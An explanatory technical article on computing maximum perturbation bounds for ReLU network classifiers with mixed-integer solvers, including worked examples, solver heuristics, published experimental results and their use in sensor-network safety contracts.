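# Maximum perturbation bounds for neural network classifiers: how mixed-integer solvers compute them, and why they do not cover rotated, shifted or rescaled inputs

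## Classifiers, norms, affine transformations and mixed-integer solvers

A maximum perturbation bound measures how much the input of a neural network classifier can change before the predicted class may change. Any change of smaller total size leaves the prediction acceptable. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017) defined the bound in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks* and computed it with a mixed-integer solver, a general-purpose optimisation program. They were considering applications such as self-driving cars, where sensor readings are noisy and an engineer needs to know how much noise the network tolerates. They also warned that such bounds do not generally cover transformations of the input such as scaling or rotation.

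Much of the interest in such bounds comes from adversarial examples, inputs that differ very little from an ordinary input but produce a radically different output. An attack algorithm can prove a network fragile by finding one, but failing to find one does not prove the network robust. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, note that new attacks have often defeated defences that looked successful when published. A bound rules out all adversarial examples within a given perturbation size, including those no one has thought to try.

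### From pixels to a predicted class

A classifier takes a list of numbers as input. For a greyscale image, the list holds one number per pixel, for instance from 0 for black to 1 for white. A feed-forward network passes this list through a fixed sequence of layers, each of which turns the list it receives into a new one. A neuron in a layer multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias, to get a result z. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, the neuron outputs max(0, z). The ReLU is called active when z is positive and inactive otherwise. Verification treats the weights and biases set during training as constants.

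Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and three hidden neurons with the weighted sums x₁ − x₂, x₂ and −x₂. Its output adds the first two ReLU values and subtracts the third:

$$\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)+\max(0,\,x_2)-\max(0,\,-x_2).$$

The network computes the larger of its two inputs. For the input (2, 5), the sums are −3, 5 and −5, the ReLUs turn them into 0, 5 and 0, and the output is 5. For (4, 1), the sums are 3, 1 and −1, the ReLUs turn them into 3, 1 and 0, and the output is 4.

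In the first case only the second neuron is active and the output is x₂. In the second case the first two are active and the output is (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁. In every ReLU network, the output is a linear function of the input plus a constant as long as the same neurons stay active, and the formula changes only where a neuron switches on or off. Such a function is called piecewise linear. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) observe in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that without the switching, a network would collapse into one matrix multiplication and one added vector, however many layers it had. Convolutions and max-pooling, two standard components of image classifiers, are also piecewise linear, so the methods for ReLU networks extend to them.

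The last layer of a classifier has one neuron per class and usually no ReLU. Its outputs are the scores, and the highest score decides the class. To read the scores as probabilities, a classifier applies the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Cheng and colleagues give an example in which softmax converts the scores −1, 2 and 3 into probabilities of 0.0132, 0.2654 and 0.7214. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, and the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores. The third class is e¹ ≈ 2.72 times as probable as the second because its score is higher by 1. Relative confidence can therefore be expressed through score differences, which are piecewise linear even though softmax is not.

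### Perturbations and their size

A perturbation is a vector ε with one entry per input number, and the perturbed input is x + ε. Take an image of four pixels and the perturbation

$$\varepsilon=(0.1,\,-0.3,\,0,\,0.2).$$

The first pixel gets brighter by 0.1, the second gets darker by 0.3, the third stays the same, and the fourth changes by 0.2. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.1 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.6. The ∞-norm is the largest absolute change, 0.3. Cheng and colleagues measure perturbations by the 1-norm, while much of the later work uses the ∞-norm.

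A perturbation bound is usable only if its norm is stated, because the norm determines which inputs the bound covers. All inputs within distance r of a chosen input form a norm ball of radius r. In the ∞-norm this ball is a box, because each pixel may change by up to r independently of the others. In the 1-norm, the absolute changes in all pixels may total at most r. For an image with four pixels and a radius of 0.6, the ∞-norm allows every pixel to change by 0.6, a total of 2.4, whereas under the 1-norm a change of 0.6 in one pixel leaves no room for change in the others. The difference grows with the number of pixels. Cheng and colleagues use handwritten digits with 24 × 24 = 576 pixels, and a 1-norm bound of 1 on such an image covers an equal change in every pixel only if each change stays below 1/576, or about 0.0017.

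Solvers compute the maximum perturbation bound by finding the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Every smaller perturbation leaves the class unchanged, so the size of this one is the radius an engineer needs. Suppose the input is a single pixel of value 0.5, and the network predicts class B for values from 0.6 to 0.8 and class A everywhere else. The bound is 0.1, because adding 0.1 is the smallest change that gives class B. A search for the largest harmless perturbation would instead return at least 0.4, since 0.9 is still class A, and that figure would be useless as a guarantee because adding only 0.1 changes the class.

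For a given input x, the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the class the network assigns is called the minimum adversarial distortion. Computing it means minimising the distance between x and x′, where x′ is a valid input that the network assigns to a different class. A class-wide bound must hold for every input that the network assigns to the class with enough confidence, so computing it also requires a search over the original inputs. An indirect method is to check whether the norm ball of a fixed radius contains a perturbation that changes the class, then repeatedly halve the range of possible radii.

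### Moving pixels and changing their values

A rotation acts on something that the input vector does not even list, namely where each pixel sits. Give every pixel a position (u, v) relative to the centre of the image. A spatial affine transformation sends this position to a new one by means of a 2×2 matrix and a translation vector:

$$\begin{pmatrix}u'\\v'\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}A_{11}&A_{12}\\A_{21}&A_{22}\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u\\v\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}t_1\\t_2\end{pmatrix}.$$

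For a rotation by the angle θ the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta&-\sin\theta\\\sin\theta&\cos\theta\end{pmatrix}$$

and the translation is zero. For a pure translation the matrix leaves positions alone (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) and only t matters. Scaling puts the scale factor on the diagonal in place of the ones. A shear has ones on the diagonal and one further non-zero entry, which slants the image. The new positions mostly fall between the points of the pixel grid, so a program also needs an interpolation rule to compute the new pixel values.

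A photometric transformation changes pixel values but not pixel positions. The usual form multiplies each value by a contrast factor c and adds a brightness β, so x becomes cx + β. With c = 0.5 and β = 0.2, a pixel of 0.8 becomes 0.6 and a pixel of 0.2 becomes 0.3. Mathematicians also call this map affine, and they use the same word for the weighted sums inside a network layer, so it helps to check whether an author means positions, pixel values or layers.

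The size of the change that an affine map of positions makes to pixel values depends on the image, so the map is not an added perturbation of bounded size. Suppose a 2×2 image is black except for a white pixel at the top right. A quarter turn anticlockwise moves the white pixel to the top left. Listed from top left to bottom right, the values change from (0, 1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 0), and the difference has a 1-norm of 2. If the bright pixel has the value 0.1 instead of 1, the norm is 0.2. If all four pixels are equally grey, the norm is 0. One can always subtract the old image from the new one and call the result a perturbation, but the angle alone does not determine its size.

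### Mixed-integer linear programs

A linear program asks for the smallest value of a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and solvers handle very large ones quickly. A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, adds the requirement that some of the variables take whole-number values. In the notation of Hoen and Gleixner (2024), in *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, it has the form

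$$\min\; c^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ax\ge b,\quad \ell\le x\le u,\quad x_i\in\mathbb{Z}\ \text{for}\ i\in\mathcal{I}.$$

(The letters c, A and x here do not stand for contrast, rotation or images.) Binary variables, which can only be 0 or 1, represent yes-or-no decisions. MILPs suit ReLU networks because each ReLU is either active or inactive, and once a binary variable fixes which, the rest of the neuron's computation is linear.

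Solvers attack a MILP by branch-and-bound. A toy problem with one whole-number variable k and one ordinary variable y, both at least zero, shows the steps:

$$\text{minimise } 5k+4y\quad\text{subject to}\quad 3k+2y\ge 7.$$

1. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement. This easier problem is the linear relaxation. Its best solution is k = 7/3, y = 0, with the value 11.67. Since the relaxation admits every solution of the original problem and more besides, the true optimum cannot lie below 11.67.
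2. The value k = 7/3 is not allowed, so the solver branches. It creates one subproblem with k ≤ 2 and another with k ≥ 3. No legitimate solution gets lost, and the fractional one drops out of both.
3. Suppose the solver takes k ≥ 3 first. The relaxation gives k = 3, y = 0 and the value 15. This solution meets all the requirements, so the optimum is at most 15. The lower bound is still 11.67, because the other branch remains open.
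4. In the branch k ≤ 2 the relaxation gives k = 2, y = 0.5 and the value 12, again a legitimate solution. Nothing in this branch can beat 12 and the other branch offers only 15, so the optimum is 12.

In larger problems the solver branches repeatedly, producing a tree. It abandons a branch when the relaxation there has no solution, when the relaxed solution already satisfies the whole-number requirements, or when the relaxed value is no better than the best valid solution found so far. The last rule saves most of the work because it removes entire subtrees without exploring them. It is also why solvers put so much effort into tightening relaxations. *Mixed Integer Programming (MIP)*, an introduction by the commercial solver company Gurobi, illustrates this tightening with five binary variables and the constraint 6x₁ + 5x₂ + 7x₃ + 4x₄ + 5x₅ ≤ 15. The last three variables cannot all equal 1,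 because 7 + 4 + 5 = 16, so the solver may add x₃ + x₄ + x₅ ≤ 2. This added constraint, called a cutting plane, removes no valid solutions but does remove some fractional ones, such as the point where those three variables equal 0.75 and the others equal zero.

Throughout the search, the solver keeps two bounds. The upper bound is the value of the best valid solution so far, called the incumbent. The lower bound is the smallest relaxed value among the branches still to be explored. The optimum lies between them, and the distance between them is the gap. Gurobi's *MIP Logging* shows the log of a run on a test problem with 145 binary variables, where the bounds start at 157,344.6 and 38,893.9, a gap of 75.3%. The solver finds the optimal solution, with value 40,005.1, before it starts branching. It then works through 313,128 nodes to prove that no better solution exists. Solvers usually stop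 slightly before the two bounds meet. Hoen and Gleixner put the default relative gap tolerances of commercial solvers between 0.01% and 0.0001%.

When the solver minimizes the size of a perturbation, the incumbent is a perturbation that changes the prediction, and its size is the upper bound. The lower bound is a radius below which no such perturbation exists. If a solver working on one image runs out of time with an upper bound of 0.8 and a lower bound of 0.5, then, rounding errors aside, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 changes the prediction, and at least one of size 0.8 does. An unfinished run therefore still gives a guarantee, though a weaker one than the exact bound.

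### Why exact answers are expensive

Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and few computer scientists expect to find one. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, prove this for the problem of deciding whether any input satisfying given linear constraints produces an output satisfying others. They repair flaws in an earlier proof by the developers of Reluplex, one of the first exact verifiers, and show that the problem remains NP-hard even for networks with one layer and a single output.

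Their proof locates the difficulty in the ReLUs. Once someone fixes which of them are active, the question becomes an ordinary linear program, so a small fixed number of ReLUs poses no problem. But 300 ReLUs allow up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, roughly a 2 followed by 90 zeros. For the hardness itself, Sälzer and Lange build networks that evaluate logical formulas. Since inputs are real numbers and not truth values, they attach to each input x a small component that computes

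$$\max\left(0,\tfrac12-x\right)+\max\left(0,x-\tfrac12\right)-\tfrac12,$$

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring a zero there forces the input to act as true or false, and a fast verifier would then also be a fast solver for a notoriously hard problem in logic.

Approximating the minimum adversarial distortion is also hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) shows that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within a factor of about ln n of the minimum distortion in the 1-norm, where n is the number of neurons. These are worst-case results, so some methods may still do well on the networks people actually train. The paper also gives algorithms that compute lower bounds on the minimum distortion. On small networks, these bounds are a third to a half of the exact value and take less than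 a ten-thousandth of Reluplex's time to compute.

Tjeng and colleagues call such methods incomplete because they leave some cases undecided. When the lower bound is below the radius of interest, the network may or may not be robust at that radius. A complete verifier, given enough time, always returns either a proof or a counterexample. With a time limit, it can also leave cases undecided, but a longer limit can resolve more of them.

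## The 2017 definition and its solution as a mixed-integer program

Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess wanted a bound that an engineer could rely on before knowing which inputs the network would receive, so they defined it for a whole class, such as the digit 5. The bound for a single image is the special case with only one input.

### The definition

Choose a class m, a confidence ratio α of at least 1, and a whole number k between 1 and the number of classes minus one. The maximum perturbation bound Φₘ is the largest value for which the following holds for every input x and every perturbation ε:

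$$\text{if}\quad p_m(x)\ge\alpha\,p_i(x)\ \text{ for all } i\ne m\quad\text{and}\quad \|\varepsilon\|_1<\Phi_m,$$

$$\text{then}\quad p_i(x+\varepsilon)\ge p_m(x+\varepsilon)\ \text{ for at most } k-1 \text{ classes } i\ne m.$$

If an input makes class m at least α times as probable as every other class, then changing the input's entries by a total of less than Φₘ leaves class m among the k most probable classes. With k = 1, class m must remain strictly more probable than every other class, so the prediction cannot change. With k = 2, at most one other class may become as probable as class m or more probable. Cheng and colleagues show a perturbed handwritten 5 for which their network assigns both 0 and 3 at least as high a probability as 5, so the perturbation counts as a failure at k = 2.

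The definition includes the confidence ratio α because without it the bound would usually be zero. Scores vary continuously with the input, so there are always inputs on the border of class m, where m ties with another class. With α = 1 and k = 1, the definition covers these border inputs, and because m has no lead on them, no positive perturbation size is safe. Raising k to 2 helps somewhat, since the bound is then zero only if two other classes tie with m on the same input. Any α above 1 removes the problem, because m then starts with a lead that only a nonzero perturbation can close.

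How confident the network has to be in its prediction depends on α and on the number of classes. If a network gives the digit 5 a probability of 0.35 and the digit 0 a probability of 0.34, the ratio is 1.03, so α = 1.1 excludes the input. Cheng and colleagues add that α = 25 leaves only inputs whose predicted class has a probability above 0.95. That is correct for two classes, where the smallest possible probability is 25/26, or about 0.96, but not for ten. With ten digits, an input can meet the condition when the predicted digit has a probability of only 25/34, or about 0.74, and each of the other nine has 1/34.

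Each class has its own bound, and the bound for the network as a whole is the smallest of them:

$$\Xi=\min(\Phi_1,\Phi_2,\dots).$$

One fragile class is enough to make this figure small, which is a reason to look at the separate bounds as well.

### From the definition to linear constraints

To compute Φₘ, the solver looks for the smallest perturbation that breaks the guarantee for at least one sufficiently confident input:

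$$\text{minimise } \sum_j|\varepsilon_j|\quad\text{subject to}\quad p_m(x)\ge\alpha\,p_i(x)\ \text{ for all } i\neq m,$$

$$\text{and at least } k \text{ classes } i\neq m \text{ have } p_i(x+\varepsilon)\ge p_m(x+\varepsilon).$$

The solver optimizes over x and ε together, searching for the most vulnerable input and the smallest perturbation that succeeds against it. The problem is not yet linear, because the network contains ReLUs and a softmax, the objective contains absolute values, and the "at least k classes" condition involves a choice among many combinations of classes.

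A network with four pixels shows how each of these turns into linear constraints. It is an illustration that appears in no published source, and a reader can check every figure given for it by hand. The pixels x₁ to x₄ run from top left to bottom right in a 2×2 image and take values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). There are two hidden neurons,

$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_2+x_3-0.5),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2),$$

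and two classes. The class "stroke" has the score h₁ − h₂ and the class "empty" always has the score 0.2. The neuron h₁ becomes active when the diagonal from bottom left to top right is bright enough. The neuron h₂ lowers the stroke score when the top left pixel is brighter than the top right one. For the image (0, 1, 0, 0), with a single white pixel at the top right, h₁ is 0.5 and h₂ is 0. The stroke score of 0.5 beats 0.2, so the prediction is "stroke".

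**The ReLUs.** For a neuron with weighted sum z and output h = max(0, z), the program contains a binary variable b and a large constant M:

$$h\ge 0,\qquad h\ge z,\qquad h\le z+M(1-b),\qquad h\le Mb.$$

If b = 1, the second and third constraints force h to equal z, and since h cannot be negative, neither can z. The fourth constraint then has no effect, because M exceeds any value that h can take. If b = 0, the first and fourth constraints force h to be 0, which satisfies the second only when z is not positive. So b = 1 stands for an active neuron and b = 0 for an inactive one. When z is zero, both values of b work and give the same output. Cheng and colleagues also include two constraints that tie b directly to the sign of z, but these follow from the other four. This formulation is called the big-M encoding. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) still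 describes it as the most widely used encoding for ReLUs in the literature, and calls the choice of the constants crucial for performance in practice.

**The constant M.** M must be at least as large as the largest absolute value z can take, or the constraints would exclude values the network can produce. To choose M, Cheng and colleagues compute a range for each neuron by interval arithmetic, starting from the known range of the inputs, instead of using one large value such as 10,000 everywhere. In the four-pixel network, x₂ and x₃ each lie between 0 and 1, so x₂ + x₃ − 0.5 lies between −0.5 and 1.5, and M = 1.5 suffices for h₁. For h₂, x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so M = 1 suffices. The ranges of the first layer's outputs then serve as input ranges for the second layer, and so on.

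**Softmax.** Because the ratio of two softmax probabilities depends only on the difference between the scores, taking logarithms turns the confidence condition into a linear one:

$$p_m\ge\alpha\,p_i\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s_m\ge\ln\alpha+s_i.$$

The conversion is exact. A ratio of 1.1 corresponds to a lead of 0.095 in score, and a ratio of 25 to a lead of 3.22.

To represent the absolute value |εⱼ| for each input entry, the program has an extra variable dⱼ with the constraints dⱼ ≥ εⱼ and dⱼ ≥ −εⱼ, and it minimises the sum of the dⱼ. Only these two constraints bound dⱼ from below, so at the optimum dⱼ equals the larger of εⱼ and −εⱼ, which is |εⱼ|.

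Each class i other than m gets a binary variable qᵢ. If qᵢ = 1, class i must score at least as high as m after the perturbation. If qᵢ = 0, a big-M term removes that requirement. The qᵢ must sum to at least k, and the solver selects the classes that can meet the requirement with the smallest perturbation.

Put together, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & \textstyle\sum_j d_j\\
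\text{subject to}\quad & d_j\ge\varepsilon_j,\quad d_j\ge-\varepsilon_j && \text{for every input entry } j,\\
& s_m(x)\ge\ln\alpha+s_i(x) && \text{for every } i\neq m,\\
& s_i(x+\varepsilon)\ge s_m(x+\varepsilon)-M(1-q_i) && \text{for every } i\neq m,\\
& \textstyle\sum_{i\ne m}q_i\ge k,\quad q_i\in\{0,1\},
\end{aligned}$$

together with the ReLU constraints. These appear twice, once for the network applied to x and once for the network applied to x + ε, because the same neuron can be active on the original input and inactive on the perturbed one. Cheng and colleagues prove that the optimum of this program is Φₘ for ReLU networks. They also treat networks whose neurons use the arctangent function. There the encoding is approximate and the result may be smaller than the true bound, which errs on the safe side.

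The two copies account for much of the computation a class-wide bound requires. For a digit classifier with 200 hidden neurons and ten classes, the program needs 400 binary variables for the ReLUs and nine for the rival classes. If the image is fixed, every value in the first copy is known, which removes 200 of those variables. Later class-wide methods, such as the one in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024), also use two copies of the network's variables and constraints.

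### The four-pixel network, solved by hand

For the single image (0, 1, 0, 0), the task is to find the smallest total change that lowers the stroke score h₁ − h₂ from 0.5 to 0.2 while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Each of the two neurons may be active or inactive on the changed image, which gives four cases, each an ordinary linear program.

| h₁ | h₂ | what the changed image must satisfy | a cheapest such image | total change |
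|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | inactive | x₂ + x₃ at most 0.7 | (0, 0.7, 0, 0) | 0.3 |
| inactive | inactive | x₂ + x₃ at most 0.5 | (0, 0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 |
| active | active | x₁ at least x₂, and 2x₂ + x₃ − x₁ at most 0.7 | (0.6, 0.6, 0, 0) | 1.0 |
| inactive | active | x₁ at least x₂, and x₂ + x₃ at most 0.5 | (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) | 1.0 |

The cases with h₂ active require larger changes because x₁ starts at 0 and x₂ at 1. Changing either pixel narrows the gap by at most the size of the change, so making them equal takes a total change of 1.0, however it is split between them. The maximum perturbation bound for the image is the smallest of the four figures, 0.3. Darkening the white pixel to 0.7 produces a tie, and no smaller total change does.

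Branch-and-bound needs only two subproblems after the first relaxation, rather than all four cases. The relaxation lets the binary variables take fractional values, and with M = 1 for h₂ its optimum is 0.2. This solution darkens the white pixel to 0.8 and sets the binary variable of h₂ to 0.1. The constraints then let h₂ take the value 0.1, although the real neuron would output 0, and the stroke score is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The solver therefore branches on this variable. The optimum is 0.3 with h₂ inactive and at least 1.0 with h₂ active, so the solver discards the active branch.

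With M = 10,000, the optimum of the same relaxation is 0. On the untouched image, a binary value of 0.00003 allows h₂ to be 0.3, which lowers the stroke score to 0.2 without any change to the pixels. The relaxation therefore gives no information until the solver branches. In this network, branching once fixes this, but with hundreds of neurons, the solver cannot discard any branches while the lower bound stays near zero.

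For the class-wide bound with ln α = 0.3, a confidence ratio of about 1.35, an input counts if its stroke score is at least 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. There are only two classes, so k is 1. The image (0, 1, 0, 0) just qualifies, but (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) is more vulnerable. Its h₁ is 0.5 and its h₂ is 0, so its stroke score is also 0.5, but x₁ and x₂ are equal and h₂ is about to become active. Lowering x₂ alone by 0.15 reduces h₁ to 0.35 and raises h₂ to 0.15, so the score drops to 0.2.

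No input allows a smaller perturbation. Changing x₂ by one unit alters the score by at most 2, since x₂ acts on both neurons. Changing x₁ or x₃ by one unit alters it by at most 1, and changing x₄ has no effect. Lowering the score by 0.3 therefore requires a perturbation of at least 0.15, so the class-wide bound for "stroke" is 0.15, half the bound for the image. The class "empty" has the same bound. For example, raising x₂ from 0.3 to 0.45 in the image (0.45, 0.3, 0.25, 0) lifts the stroke score from −0.1 to 0.2. The bound for the whole network at this confidence ratio is therefore also 0.15.

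For the class "stroke" the same reasoning gives a bound of (ln α)/2, up to ln α = 1.3. For larger α the program has no solution, because the stroke score never exceeds 1.5 and its lead over "empty" never exceeds 1.3. In the ∞-norm the image's bound is still 0.3, since darkening x₂ is still the only change that helps. But the class-wide bound for "stroke" falls to 0.075, because x₁ can rise while x₂ and x₃ fall, and these changes together lower the score by 4 per unit.

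### Three ways to speed up the solver

Interval arithmetic overestimates ranges because it ignores the dependence between neurons in a layer. Suppose another neuron in the four-pixel network added h₁ and h₂. Their ranges are 0 to 1.5 and 0 to 1, so interval arithmetic would give the sum an upper bound of 2.5. The sum never exceeds 1.5, because a bright x₂ raises h₁ and lowers h₂. These overestimates grow from layer to layer, and M grows with them.

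Cheng and colleagues reduce the problem by looking back over several layers at once. For each neuron they set up a small MILP containing only the neuron and, for example, the two layers before it, and solve it for the largest and smallest values the neuron can take. The programs within a layer are independent, so they can run in parallel. Cheng and colleagues note that each program must run to the end, or the bounds may be wrong. If the solver stops early, the best value found so far may understate the range, and an M that is too small excludes perturbations that really exist, which makes the final bound too large. Similar small programs can uncover relations between the binary variables of different neurons.

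They also have the solver branch on the binary variables of the first hidden layer before those of deeper layers, because the neurons there depend only on the input and influence all later layers.

The remaining heuristic gives the solver a starting solution and is useful mainly for class-wide bounds. The solver first finds any input that meets the confidence condition, which needs only one copy of the network and no perturbation. It then computes the bound for that input alone. The result becomes the first incumbent of the full problem, which also gets a constraint limiting the perturbation to at most that bound. In the four-pixel network, the solver might begin with (0, 1, 0, 0) and the value 0.3. It can then discard every branch whose relaxation value is at least 0.3 and search only for smaller values, down to 0.15.

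### Results: digits one at a time, small controllers class-wide

Cheng and colleagues ran their experiments with CPLEX, a commercial solver from IBM, on three kinds of network. The first recognises handwritten digits from MNIST. The second controls an agent in a simple game and has 27 inputs, because each of the agent's nine sensors measures the distance to apples, poison and walls. The third drives a car in DeepTraffic, a highway simulation built for a course at MIT, and outputs decisions such as changing lane or accelerating. All the experiments used k = 2.

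For the digits, they asked whether a perturbation of a given size δ could break the guarantee for one image at a time, and did not compute Φ for any class. The solver had one hour and 12 threads per question. The table lists some of the times in seconds.

| network (hidden neurons) | class of the input | δ | such a perturbation | M = 10,000 | M from intervals | with look-back and branching order |
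|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent (300) | 0 | 0.025 | does not exist | 1.9 | 0.1 | not tried |
| digits (100) | 0 | 0.075 | does not exist | 477.8 | 186.8 | 35.1 |
| digits (100) | 0 | 0.1 | does not exist | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 2,015.9 |
| digits (100) | 1 | 0.025 | does not exist | 516.8 | 763.9 | 40.5 |
| digits (100) | 1 | 0.05 | exists | 0.5 | 0.3 | 328.3 |
| digits (200) | 0 | 0.05 | does not exist | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | 65.5 |
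| digits (200) | 1 | 0.05 | exists | over 3,600 | 261.4 | 3,197.6 |
| digits (200) | 2 | 0.05 | unknown | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |

The solver solved 12 of the 20 digit problems with the uniform M, 13 with interval arithmetic and 18 with the two heuristics. Most of the gain came on the larger network, which has four layers of 50 neurons, where the number solved rose from three out of ten to eight. Interval arithmetic alone helped less than one might expect. In five cases the solver finished with both the uniform M and interval arithmetic but took more than 100 seconds each time, and in four of these it was slower with interval arithmetic.

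The heuristics save time when no perturbation exists, because the solver then has to exclude every possibility and a tighter relaxation excludes more of them at once. Where a perturbation does exist, the solver may find it within a second, and the time spent on dozens of small preliminary programs is wasted. In all six of these cases the heuristics took longer than interval arithmetic alone. Cheng and colleagues accept this because they care about the hard instances. More processors also helped, up to about 32 threads. Going from 32 to 64 made little difference on the network with 200 hidden neurons, though the gains lasted longer on some larger problems.

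Class-wide bounds exist only for the controllers, which are small networks. The agent network has 15 hidden neurons here instead of 300, and the driving networks have 70. Computing the bounds took 12 parallel threads for the agent network and 360 for the driving networks.

| network | inputs | hidden neurons | class | α | Φₘ | time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1537 | 0.4 |
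| agent | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.3006 | 0.3 |
| agent | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.7666 | 0.1 |
| agent | 27 | 15 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.2730 | 0.1 |
| agent | 27 | 15 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.6904 | 1.5 |
| driving | 30 | 70 | 0 | 4.022 | 11.3475 | 421.58 |
| driving | 30 | 70 | 3 | 78.0305 | 69.9109 | 86.40 |
| driving | 45 | 70 | 2 | 13.5258 | 7.6226 | 124.46 |
| driving | 60 | 70 | 2 | 2.2704 | 0.8089 | 2,246.8 |

In the first four rows, the bound grows with the confidence ratio α. It rises a little faster than ln α, from 1.6 times ln α in the first row to 2.4 times in the fourth. Cheng and colleagues point out that a high α also makes the harder problems solvable. Setting α close to the largest value the network ever reaches, which a simpler MILP can find beforehand, leaves only a small region of very confident inputs to search. A bound at α = 78 does not cover traffic situations in which two decisions are nearly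 equal, where a little noise is most likely to matter.

The choice of k = 2 weakens these figures further, because they guarantee only that at most one other decision scores as high as the original or higher. Sensor noise within the bound can therefore still make a car switch from "accelerate" to "change lane". Guaranteeing that the decision stays the same requires k = 1, which gives an equal or smaller bound.

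Comparing the driving bounds with the agent's also does not show that the driving networks are more robust, because Cheng and colleagues do not state how they scaled the inputs. In the simulation, which Fridman, Terwilliger and Jenik (2018) describe in *DeepTraffic*, each cell of a grid around the car holds the speed of the vehicle occupying it, or zero if the cell is free. The other cars start at 65 miles per hour. If the networks received these speeds unchanged, a total change of 69.9 would be modest, because a car covers at least four cells and a sensor that missed one car at 65 miles per hour would change the input by at least 260.

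Later experiments suggest that 70 hidden neurons was close to the limit for exact class-wide answers. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, studied the related question of how far any output can move when each input entry changes by at most a fixed amount. They encoded two copies of the network in the same way, with big-M constraints. On small networks that predict fuel consumption, solving the exact MILP took 0.8 seconds for 16 hidden neurons and 74 seconds for 32, and did not finish within 24 hours for 64. The two sets of times are not directly comparable, because they used a four-core desktop-sized machine and had no confidence condition to shrink the search, but the growth from 32 to 64 neurons is steep. Their own method relaxes most of the ReLUs and returns a safe overestimate of the output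 change instead of the exact value. It handled more than 5,000 hidden neurons within five hours.

The 2017 encoding can handle larger networks when the problem requires only one copy of the network. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) applied it to a network with 84 inputs that suggests manoeuvres on a highway. The solver searched over inputs, with no perturbation involved, for the largest leftward velocity the network could ever suggest while another vehicle was on the left. It took 5.4 seconds for four layers of 10 neurons and 13,351 seconds for four layers of 50, and ran out of time for four layers of 60. Size was not the only factor, since four layers of 25 took 28 seconds and four layers of 20 took 549. For the largest network, the solver could still prove in about three hours that the velocity never exceeds 3 metres per second, which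 was easier than finding the exact maximum. Networks trained on the same data also differed in safety. The maximum was 0.47 for one and 2.11 for another, a difference that only verification would have revealed.

### A contract between sensors and network

Cheng and colleagues intended the bound for use in what engineers call an assume-guarantee contract. The team that builds the network would compute Φ and state the assumption that the total sensor error stays below it. The team that builds the sensors would have to guarantee this. Neither team needs to know how the other's part works, and a safety case for the whole vehicle can treat the two parts separately.

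Only a class-wide bound can serve this purpose, because a bound for one image holds only for that image, and nobody knows in advance which images a camera will capture. Wang and colleagues add that certifying each input as it arrives would take too long in most practical systems, and would not help with predictions about the next few seconds because those inputs do not exist yet.

The confidence condition refers to the noise-free input, but it can be applied to the noisy reading that the vehicle sees, because the definition holds for all inputs. Suppose the network assigns the reading to class m with the required confidence, and the sensor error is below Φₘ with k = 1. The true input then differs from the reading by less than Φₘ, so the network would also have assigned it to class m. The vehicle can check the confidence of each reading while driving and treat readings that fall short as not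 covered by the contract. The contract guarantees only that noise did not change the decision, so whether the network classifies clean inputs correctly has to be tested separately.

The 1-norm makes the contract hard to meet for sensors with many readings, because manufacturers usually specify the error of each reading and the 1-norm adds these errors up. The agent in the game has 27 inputs and, at α = 1.1, a bound of 0.1537. If all 27 readings can be off by the same amount at once, that amount must be less than 0.0057. Cheng and colleagues mention that other norms are possible and that the choice depends on the application.

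Wang and colleagues worked out a complete contract of this kind for a simulated cruise control. A network estimates the distance to the car ahead from a camera image of 24 × 48 pixels, and a controller sets the acceleration. Their analysis of the controller shows that the vehicle stays safe as long as the distance estimate is wrong by no more than 0.14. They assume that camera noise changes no pixel value by more than 2/255, and they prove that such noise shifts the estimate by at most 0.0568. They take the network's ordinary error to be at most 0.0730, which brings the total to 0.1298, within the limit. In more than 1,000 minutes of simulation with adversarial noise of the assumed size, the estimate never left the safe range. With noise of 10/255, about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state. The argument is weakest at the figure of 0.0730, because it is only the largest error observed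 on a set of images, and no proof rules out a larger one on other images.

A contract is also useful only if it states its assumption. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) finds that guarantees for systems that depend on sensor data often omit their assumptions about sensing, which makes it hard to tell whether the guarantees apply to a real system. It recommends stating bounds on noise, dropouts and delays, and showing how the guarantee changes as those bounds loosen. A maximum perturbation bound makes its assumption about noise explicit by construction, as long as the norm, α and k are reported with the number.

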